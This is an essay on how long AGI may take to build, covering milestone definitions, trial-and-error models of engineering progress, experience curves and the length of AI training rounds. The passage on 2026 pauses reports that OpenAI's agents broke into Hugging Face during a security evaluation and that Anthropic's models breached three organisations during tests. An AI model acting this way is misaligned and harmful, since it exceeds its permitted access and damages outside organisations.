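# How Long It Takes to Engineer General AI: Iteration, Production and the Historical Record

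## What is being timed and which parts add up to the total

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. AI research began, by most accounts, at Dartmouth College in 1956, and a machine with general intelligence was one of its central aims from the start. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined the term in 2002, and Goertzel wanted to distinguish broad machines from programs with a single skill. He meant systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could also learn to solve unfamiliar problems. Forecasters today mostly leave out self-understanding and ask what work a system can do and, quite often, what it costs to run.

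A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Nobody can know the date exactly, so a timeline is a probability distribution. A forecaster might give AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within five years, 50 per cent within twenty and 90 per cent within sixty. People usually quote the 50 per cent point, called the median. Medians from different forecasters can be decades apart, partly because the forecasters are timing different events.

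### Where forecasters put the finish line

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson uses AGI to mean computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. If a program could do an accountant's job perfectly but only at ten times an accountant's wages, AGI in this sense would not yet have arrived.

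The Forecasting Research Institute gives a longer definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the forecasts of a standing panel of experts. The system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This cost limit is looser than Davidson's, but one occupation in which the system falls short is enough to delay the date at which the definition is met. The institute also fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, so the standard does not change as people change how they work.

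Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, give two wordings for it: machines that outperform humans at every task, and machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Those are very different bars. (Language models drafted most of that review and its human authors checked it, so its paraphrases deserve some caution.)

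Wording can change survey answers a lot. In the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median date for "full automation of labour" was 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job too, and it is hard to believe respondents had a considered reason for such a long gap. The AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), cites framing effects in the same survey as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI.

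The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when milestones will be reached inside an AI company. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder as the point at which such a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the superhuman AI researcher as the point at which the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and use only automated ones than keep the world's best human team without any AI. Getting from the first milestone to the second takes what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Neither milestone requires any competence in law or medicine, so both could come before AGI in Davidson's sense. The group uses a separate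 term, top-expert-dominating AI, for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

Forecasters also use other definitions of the goal. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, forecasts "powerful AI", which must match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, according to a company statement quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics in its definition of AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, finds that definition both too strict and too loose, because an AI that could do remote office work might fail the robotics requirement, while one that could not carry out long projects might meet the whole definition. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) would drop the term AGI and have people name the milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research.

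### Whether AGI already exists

People who agree about what current systems can do may still disagree about whether one of them is AGI. After OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. The management scholar Ethan Mollick called o3 a "jagged AGI", a system far better at some tasks than at others. People were still arguing about this in late 2026. That November, The Indian Express described AGI as hypothetical in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

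The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any event will show that AGI has been achieved, the way an explosion showed the Manhattan Project's engineers that they had succeeded. *AGI is not a milestone*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, sorts definitions of AGI by what an observer would have to look at. If AGI means that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, the observer has to look at the whole economy, because the outcome depends on what people allow AI to do. In their example, no AI can do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable it is, as long as society refuses to let AI run large experiments on people. If AGI means human-like understanding inside the machine, nobody knows how to observe it. If it means high scores on a set of tests, developers can aim at the tests and produce a system that passes them but isn't much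 use elsewhere.

This is a good argument against treating an announcement of AGI as news. It is weaker against a milestone like the superhuman AI researcher, since people inside the company would have a fair idea of whether they still needed their human colleagues. Even that milestone's definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face in such a pure form.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

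Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. The law review site Jotwell gives a legal example. Building the next large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is invention. Using that model to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* further splits diffusion into early adoption, as when individuals make simple apps with AI, and a later stage of adaptation.

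Sarma and colleagues divide the forecasts in nearly the same way. Computer scientists usually predict when a capability will first exist, probably inside the company that developed it, while economists usually predict measurable effects on productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Economic forecasts often concern "transformative AI", Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

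| Milestone | Event that stops the clock | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines can do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it | Invention |
| AGI as Davidson defines it | Programs can do virtually any cognitive task at no more than human cost | Invention, with a price limit |
| Automated coder | An AI company would give up its programmers before its AI coding tools | Invention, with use inside one company |
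| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would choose automated researchers over the best human team without AI | Invention, with use inside one company |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Most of the panel agrees that a system on sale meets the bar | Innovation |
| Transformative AI | The economy or society changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | Diffusion |

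Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, includes in his list of things to time how long it will be until human decisions can no longer change how events play out. That point might come before or after most of the entries in the table.

Researchers disagree about how much time separates invention from diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, because firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise before they benefit from a new capability. Sarma and colleagues agree that electricity spread slowly in this way, but note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and that sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since trying a chatbot takes far less effort than rebuilding a hospital's procedures around one. Nobody can turn a forecast of invention into a forecast of economic change by adding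 a standard number of years.

### The quantities forecasters track

A language model is in effect a very large set of numbers, and developers train it by adjusting those numbers until it gives good responses. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Running the finished model is called inference. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model. The Forecasting Research Institute caps the cost of inference at five times the cost of human labour.

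Better algorithms need less compute to reach the same result, so forecasters multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. If a company trains its new model with four times the compute of the last one, and its new methods need only a third as many operations for the same result, effective compute has risen twelvefold.

Neither number directly measures what a model can do, so many forecasters use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR based on how long skilled people need to complete tasks, chiefly in software. A 50 per cent time horizon of five hours means that an AI system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the system itself may take much less time. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025.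 The capabilities index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation, is broader and combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Scores like these can show whether models are improving faster than before, but no point on the scale is defined as AGI.

### Rounds, time per round and waiting

Engineers seldom get a new technology right at the first attempt. They design a version, build it, test it and correct what failed, and one such pass is a round. In AI a round might be one generation of a model: the developer trains it, finds out where it falls short, and changes the data or the method for the next. The total then has a simple form:

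*development time = rounds needed × time per round + waiting for hardware*

Suppose a technology needs 20 rounds of six months each, and the hardware always arrives on time. Development takes ten years. If engineers cut each round to three months, it takes five years. If rounds stay at six months but the problem turns out to be harder and needs 40 of them, it takes 20 years. With both changes, the total is ten years again, because halving the length of each round offsets doubling the number of rounds.

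Adding a two-year wait for a hardware factory raises the original total from ten years to twelve, and the total with three-month rounds from five years to seven. Halving the length of each round therefore no longer halves the total.

The time per round in the formula is an average, since rounds differ in length. Only rounds that depend on the results of earlier ones add to the count, so ten laboratories that each run a round in the same six months have not completed ten rounds in sequence. Waiting counts only when engineers have nothing useful to do in the meantime. The size of a round is a matter of choice. Someone who counts single experiments will find many more and much shorter rounds than someone who counts generations of models, but both should arrive at the same total. AI assistance can reduce the total by shortening rounds or by getting more progress out of each one, so that fewer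 are necessary.

The number of rounds is the hardest of these quantities to know. A company can look up how long its last few rounds took, and builders of chip factories have past projects to go by, but the number of rounds needed becomes certain only when the last one succeeds. Estimating it before then requires knowing what is still missing, and Davidson warns that a forecaster who maps out the steps to AGI may be mistaken about which steps it requires. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that a system with o3's architecture could not learn new skills from experience without an explicit update to its training, and they called learning on the fly an open research problem. Few rounds may remain if ordinary improvement from one model to the next supplies that ability, but if it takes a discovery, the record of past rounds gives little idea of how many attempts will be needed.

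The AI Futures Project had the same difficulty with a much narrower target. Its original model extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the length at which AI would fully automate coding, and the forecasters had to guess that length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They have since added two other measures, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers and the revenue of AI companies. For each of these, they must also judge what value would indicate that the target has been reached.

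Uncertainty about the number of rounds gives a timeline its long tail. Suppose that each round lasts six months, and that a forecaster gives a 25 per cent chance that the technology needs 10 rounds, a 50 per cent chance that it needs 20 and a 25 per cent chance that it needs 80. The median is ten years, but the average is a little over sixteen because of the one-in-four chance that the work takes forty years. Even a perfect measurement of how long a round lasts would not narrow that spread.

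## How repeated trials add up to a working technology

Engineers need many rounds because they can rarely work out in advance how the parts of a new design will behave together. Walter Vincenti spent seventeen years as an aeronautical engineer at the government research body that preceded NASA, and later became a historian of technology. His 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* explains how engineers get knowledge that they cannot yet get from science. In *What Engineers Know*, a 1997 interview in Invention & Technology, he said that anyone who needs brand-new knowledge has to try things. He called this "blind variation and selective retention", a phrase he borrowed from the psychologist Donald Campbell. The variation is blind because engineers cannot foresee how the ideas they test will turn out, but it is not random, since they discard many ideas before they test anything.

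One of his examples is the Britannia Bridge in Wales. In the late 1840s a railway had to cross the Menai Strait. British engineers thought a suspension bridge would be too flexible for trains, and an arch would have blocked the masts of Royal Navy ships. Robert Stephenson, the railway's chief engineer, proposed running the trains inside two wrought-iron tubes with unsupported spans of 450 feet. In tests, the thin plates along the top buckled under compression. Nobody had studied this problem, so he and his colleagues had to solve it by trial and error, without a theory to start from. Hardly anyone built another bridge of that kind, but other engineers used the new knowledge of buckling in cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft.

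Theory often comes after the working machine. Thermodynamics began with people trying to explain steam engines that already ran, and Vincenti was still working on the theory of airflow near the speed of sound after an aircraft had flown faster than sound. Even when a theory exists, a designer has to know how far to trust it. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes how research engineers run experiments to find that out.

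### Two hundred wings and ten thousand catalysts

The Wright brothers designed their 1900 and 1901 gliders from published tables of air pressure, and both performed worse than expected. They measured only a third of the lift they had calculated for the 1901 glider, according to NASA's *Wright Wind Tunnel Models*. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a six-foot wooden box with a fan to blow air through it. They also built two balances to measure the lift and drag of miniature steel wings. They quickly tested 100 to 200 shapes, then chose about 30 to measure in detail. Most of these formed small series in which the brothers changed one feature at a time. Three flat plates, for example, had the same area but different ratios of span to width.

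Other accounts give different numbers. The National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901* lists more than 200 surfaces tested in about two months. For the detailed tests, the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives 38 wings and *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* gives 57. By any of these counts, the tunnel made each trial much faster. The brothers had been building one full-size glider a year, while 200 surfaces in two months is more than three a day.

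The tests also showed that the brothers had gone wrong by using tables that didn't apply to their wing shape. The tables came from the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal and were accurate for his own wing shape. Wilbur Wright wrote that the brothers based their 1902 wing on the average performance of three of their models, rather than copying one, so they had learned something about wings in general as well as which model was best. Vincenti's book contrasts them with French experimenters who began at about the same time, did little theoretical analysis and had to judge each variation by flying it.

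Some searches take far more trials. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia, now used mostly for fertiliser, in the laboratory by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen. The reaction needs a catalyst, a substance that speeds it up without being consumed. Osmium and uranium both worked, but neither suited a factory. Carl Bosch, who developed the high-pressure equipment at the German company BASF, explained in his Nobel lecture that the osmium supply would have supported only a very moderate output and that uranium was extremely sensitive to oxygen and water (Bosch, 1932). Alwin Mittasch led BASF's search for a better catalyst, which took more than 10,000 experiments according to Tokyo Tech. BASF settled on iron with small amounts of other substances mixed in, and the first plant opened in 1913.

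Chemists still do not fully understand why that mixture works so well. According to *Decoding technical multi-promoted ammonia synthesis catalysts*, experiments on single crystals have explained the reaction's molecular steps in detail but do not fully capture the interactions inside the industrial catalyst, which was introduced more than 110 years ago.

Better guidance can cut the number of trials. According to the Fritz Haber Institute's *Fast Learning Collaboration with BasCat leads to Discovery of a New Catalytic Promoter* (2024), a team found an additive that improves a catalyst for turning propane into propylene in a few weeks, with fewer than 100 experiments. The institute, which is announcing its own success, says the result rivals catalysts that came out of decades of research. This does not show that chemists have become a hundred times more efficient since Mittasch, because the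 reactions differ and the later team had a century of catalyst chemistry to draw on. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a search today needs as many trials as a similar one did in 1910.

Ten thousand trials need not mean ten thousand rounds, since chemists can test many mixtures side by side before they choose the next batch.

### The best of many random draws

The simplest mathematical model of trial and error has a single part and gives the inventor no skill at all. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, supposed that people look for cheaper methods by drawing at random from a fixed population of possibilities, and that they keep the cheapest one so far. Suppose a draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest possible cost. The expected cost of the best method after *t* draws is then

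*cost = 1 / (1 + t)*

One draw gives an average cost of 0.5, nine draws give 0.1 and 99 draws give 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in cost therefore takes roughly ten times as many draws as the one before.

This happens because the better the current method is, the harder it is to beat. When the current cost is 0.1, one draw in ten is lower, but once the cost has fallen to 0.01, only one in a hundred is. A successful draw still halves the cost on average, so improvements become rarer but stay as large in percentage terms.

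Muth's result is a power law, meaning that cost varies as a fixed power of the number of attempts. His theory also allows for improvements that arrive irregularly and cost reductions that eventually stop, both of which a smooth curve leaves out. One would expect the reductions to stop if the fixed population of possibilities runs out.

### When the parts depend on one another

Most technologies have many parts, and a change to one often spoils another. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, extended the model to cover this. In their version a part can be a physical component or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do with a forklift or a conveyor belt. Each part has a cost, and the cost of the technology is the sum. One attempt at improvement has four steps:

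1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find every part whose cost depends on it, including the part itself. There are *d* parts in this group.
3. Draw a new random cost for each part in the group.
4. If the group's new total is lower than its old total, keep all the new costs. If not, keep all the old ones.

After a large number of attempts, cost follows the rule

*cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γd))*

The symbol γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single part. At low costs, the chance that one random draw costs less than *c* is proportional to *c* to the power γ. Halving *c* therefore halves that chance if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

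Group size matters so much because all the costs in a group change together, and an attempt succeeds only if their total falls. With γ = 1, if a part affects nothing else and its cost is a tenth of the maximum, one draw in ten will improve it. In a group of three parts, each with a cost at a tenth of the maximum, the three new draws must total less than 0.3 of the maximum, which happens about once in 220 attempts. Once all three costs have fallen to a hundredth of the maximum, an attempt succeeds about once in 220,000. This is why a tenfold reduction in cost with *d* = 3 takes a thousand times as many attempts.

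| Parts that change together (*d*), with γ = 1 | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many |
| 3 | about 21% | 1,000 times as many |
| 5 | about 13% | 100,000 times as many |

The total number of parts does not appear in the formula. A design with more parts starts with a longer slow phase, but its cost then falls at the same rate as that of a smaller design with the same *d*. McNerney and colleagues suggest that engineers could speed up long-run improvement by reducing the connections between parts.

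In most real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. A part can improve whenever an attempt succeeds in any group that includes it, so in the long run its pace depends on the smallest of those groups. The pace of the whole technology depends on its slowest part, the one whose smallest group is largest. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven parts. When one part was much harder to improve than the rest, it came to make up most of the remaining cost, and total cost then stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly between them. When four parts were equally hard to improve, their separate steps averaged out and progress was smoother. A long stall is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit, since a single hard-to-improve part can also cause one.

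Real engineers should do better than the model. In the model, attempts are random and ignore earlier results, and the pattern of connections never changes. A designer can use physics, remember what failed and rearrange the parts so that fewer of them interfere with one another. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge all this. The formula is also difficult to use for forecasting, because γ is hard to measure separately and nobody keeps a count of attempts.

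### Why growing effort makes progress look steady

If a field makes the same number of attempts every year, its progress under the power law slows nearly to a halt. Suppose *d* is 3 and γ is 1. Halving the cost reached at the end of the first year requires eight times as many attempts in total, which takes seven more years. Halving it again takes another 56 years.

Computer chips did not slow down like that, and neither did many other technologies. One explanation is that people kept increasing the effort. If the total number of attempts grows exponentially at a rate *g*, the power law becomes

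*cost ∝ (e^(gt))^(−1/(γd)) = e^(−gt/(γd))*

where *t* is now time in years. Cost falls by the same percentage every year. If total attempts double every two years, cost halves every two years when *d* is 1, every six years when *d* is 3 and every ten years when *d* is 5.

A steady exponential trend is thus compatible with attempts that succeed less and less often, as long as the number of attempts grows fast enough. In that case, progress would slow if effort merely stopped growing. Economists have found the same pattern in national statistics. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* starts from the puzzle that research employment in the United States grew for decades while productivity growth in manufacturing did not speed up, and offers a model in which researchers sample from probability distributions, much as in Muth's model. The pattern also matters for AI, where research effort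 has grown alongside the results.

### Experience curves and how well they predict

Nobody counts attempts, so researchers use a substitute, usually the total number of units an industry has produced. An experience curve is the observed pattern in which unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time that total doubles. Its use in manufacturing goes back to T. P. Wright's 1936 study of the cost of building aircraft. McNerney and colleagues give 20 per cent as a typical figure, so the 200th unit costs 80 per cent as much as the 100th. In their formula, this corresponds to a γ*d* of about 3. This tests the formula only weakly, because some value of γ*d* would have fitted almost any percentage.

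Forecasters call this relationship Wright's law. An alternative is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year whatever the level of production. Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared the two, along with several other formulas, on data for 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was "not far behind", according to a passage from their paper quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also put Wright's law only slightly ahead. When one law's forecast was badly off, the other's usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. This would be expected if production mostly grows exponentially, because cumulative production then doubles on a regular schedule and the two laws give nearly the same predictions.

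*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimates how far off such forecasts are likely to be. Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning it falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. They allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next. They then used past data on 53 technologies to make forecasts and compared these with the actual costs. After rescaling, the forecast errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution.

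In a forecast like this, random shocks accumulate, and any error in the estimated average rate repeats every year. Suppose that a technology's cost has fallen by an average of 10 per cent a year for ten years, with a typical shock of 15 per cent a year (both on a logarithmic scale) and no carry-over of shocks from one year to the next. The central forecast for ten years from now is 37 per cent of today's cost, but there is only about a two-in-three chance that the cost will be between 19 and 72 per cent of today's. Half of the variance comes from future shocks, and the other half from having only ten years of data to estimate the average. The range would be narrower if past progress had been smoother, but better curve fitting could not eliminate it.

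Higher production might make things cheaper, but cheaper things also sell better, and costs may fall over time for reasons unrelated to production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War to separate these effects. The armed forces bought weapons because of the war, so falling prices were not the main reason orders rose. Production also rose and then fell, according to the INET Oxford seminar abstract for the study, so output, cumulative output and time did not all move together as they usually do. Lafond and colleagues attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to a trend independent of it.

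This is good evidence that experience lowers costs, but that a simple experience curve exaggerates its effect. If the same equal split held in a civilian industry whose costs fell by 20 per cent per doubling, instantly doubling its cumulative production would cut costs by only about 11 per cent. The rest of the fall would come with time, presumably from advances made elsewhere. It is uncertain whether a split measured in wartime factories applies to other industries.

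### Waiting for a missing idea

These models all describe improving something that already works. McNerney's starts with a complete design whose parts already have costs, and nobody can plot an experience curve until there are units to count. Mittasch's 10,000 experiments likewise began only after Haber had shown that the synthesis was feasible. Before that, according to Tokyo Tech, the chemist Walther Nernst had accused Haber of miscalculating. The count of 10,000 leaves out the time when chemists did not know whether the process could work. The Wrights' 200 surfaces solved the problem of the wing, but the brothers still needed an engine, propellers and a way to control the aircraft in flight.

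In Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), applied researchers search within a given distribution of possibilities, as Muth's inventors do, and basic research shifts the distribution itself. Applied research is most productive when the technology in use is far behind basic knowledge. As technology catches up, improvements become harder to find, and in the long run it can advance only as fast as basic knowledge does. Extra applied effort narrows the gap but does not raise the long-run rate.

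According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), the models in Muth's line, including McNerney's, leave out this exchange between science and technology. The paper also describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which electronic logic circuits evolve towards set goals. Complex circuits appeared only after circuits of intermediate complexity had. If real inventions depend on intermediate steps in the same way, a thousand direct attempts at the final goal may achieve nothing, and the useful work may be happening in a field where nobody is counting attempts.

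## How long one round of AI development takes

AI developers announce when they release a model but rarely say when they began work on it. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the length of a full round from the few stages whose durations are public.

### From an idea to a released model

A round starts with an idea, such as a new way to select training data. Researchers code the idea and test it on a small model. If it helps, they repeat the test on larger models, because some methods that work at a small scale stop helping at a large one. They use the ideas that still help in the final training run, which produces the model the company means to release. For most of this run the model learns to predict text, a stage called pre-training. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the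 training strengthens behaviour that scored well. Testers look for dangerous abilities, the company releases the model, and customers find faults that developers will try to fix in the next round.

The leading developers do not routinely publish how long their coding or experiments take. Some experiments are short. Training the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 12 hours on eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) in 2017, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about two months on around 16,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips, probably from May to September 2024.

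Epoch counts GPT-4.5 among the models OpenAI released by the end of March 2025, so any remaining post-training, the safety tests and the release preparations took at most about six months. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a gap of about three months between a company's spending on a model and its release. This is a rule of thumb for matching accounts to models, not a measurement.

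| Stage | Public evidence on its length | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and code | No figure from the leading developers | Nothing, although earlier results suggest many of the ideas |
| Small experiment | Sometimes hours (12 for the first transformer) | Working code |
| Scaled-up experiment | No figure from the leading developers | A good result at small scale |
| Full training run | About 2 months for Llama 3.1 405B, 3 to 5½ months for GPT-4.5 | A choice of method and data, and enough chips |
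| Post-training and safety tests | No separate figures; perhaps 3 to 6 months including preparations for release | A trained base model |
| Feedback from use | Days to years, depending on how soon errors show | Release, or a trial inside the company |

### What can run in parallel

A company with enough researchers and chips can test hundreds of ideas at once. But it cannot sensibly start the final training run until it has chosen among them, or finish post-training until that run has produced a model.

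The final run is a long sequence of steps. At each step the model processes a batch of text, and the developer's software adjusts the model's numbers before the next batch. Extra chips can process a bigger batch in the same time, which reduces the number of steps. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* explains that beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, a bigger batch adds little to what the model learns per step. A company with a hundred times as many chips therefore can't count on finishing a hundred-day run in a day.

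Most of the computing happens outside the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs for the models OpenAI released made up 9.6 per cent of that. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final run by multiplying the number of chips by the hours and the hourly price. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $346 million.

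Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, and found 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. Companies behind the leaders may need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked. Of the two, only MiniMax's figure fits this idea, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

The OpenAI figure relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and on a guess about how the company spread its research costs over time. It is also old, and the split may have changed since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The figure also measures a share of spending, not of time. Experiments can run side by side, so the final run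 may take up a tenth of the money and a much larger share of the time.

### Why training runs have a useful maximum length

A developer could keep training the same model for years. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that this would be a mistake, because a competitor who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting early gives the model more time to train, and waiting lets each dollar buy more. If the training that a dollar buys per year improves at a continuous rate *g*, a run of *L* years that ends at the deadline delivers

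*useful training per dollar ∝ L × e^(−gL)*

The best length for a training run is *L* = 1/*g*, where *g* is the yearly growth rate of the gains from waiting. Counting only better chips, Sevilla and colleagues used a *g* of 0.28, which gives 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms raised *g* to 0.82 and cut the best length to 1.2 years. Adding fast-growing budgets cut it to 6.5 months. However, a developer who can add newly bought chips during a run has less reason to wait for a bigger budget, and a correction from May 2026 puts the best length in that case at 10.2 months.

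Epoch AI has since updated the inputs. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, the useful limit on a training run is 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2. Frontier runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend they reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Extending the trend back from May 2027 gives runs of about seven and a half months at the end of 2026, though no company has confirmed such a figure. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

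The limit is soft. At the 2022 rates of improvement in chips and algorithms, a nine-month run delivers about 90 per cent as much as the ideal run of nearly 15 months, and stopping early avoids a good deal of trouble. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta, while training its OPT model, could not keep a cluster of 128 machines running for more than a day or two without a failure.

Developers probably don't choose run lengths this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the model with past runs and found them consistent with all of its upper limits except the shortest, but the data did not support the model's account of how researchers decide. A defender of the argument replied on LessWrong that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but that a limit of around a year should still roughly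 hold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that OpenAI made this kind of trade-off, passing up a larger GPT-5 because market pressure left too little time.

### Releases and deliberate stops

According to the release dates listed with Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The gap between numbered generations fell from 29 months to 13, although companies decide for themselves which models get a new number. The top-ranked model changes much more often. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 7 September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had passed them both by 29 September.

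The three weeks at the top do not measure how long a round takes, because several companies work through overlapping rounds and one company can post-train the same base model several times. A round that reuses a base model can skip the slowest step in the table. For example, Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its o-series reasoning models of 2024 on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and assumes that this took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train those base models.

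Companies also paused some work deliberately in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. According to the Axios article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic had found that its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

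In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause began with no fixed length. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

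A two-week stop adds about 12 per cent to a four-month run. It delays the next model by the full two weeks only if the rest of the round is waiting for that run. If stops like these become routine, a forecaster who measures rounds from the uninterrupted years before 2026 will underestimate how long future rounds take.

### Fast and slow feedback

The last stage of a round, finding out what went wrong, varies most in length. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, or check every line of a formal proof, without waiting for a person. A model can therefore attempt huge numbers of coding and mathematics problems within one training run and learn from each result. Feedback is even faster in board games, where the program AlphaZero surpassed the best human chess players after a few hours of playing against itself.

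Medicine is much slower. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The tool was therefore partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made, and nobody caught this before hospitals used it.

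Another reason organisations are slow to learn from is that much of what their staff know is not written down. A model may need to work at a firm to learn how that firm handles awkward customers, and what it learns may not apply to other firms.

### Self-driving cars

Driving has the longest record of this slow kind of feedback. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a 1986 Carnegie Mellon University demonstration in which a truck drove itself on roads. Around 2014, a car from Waymo, now Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove Karpathy around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

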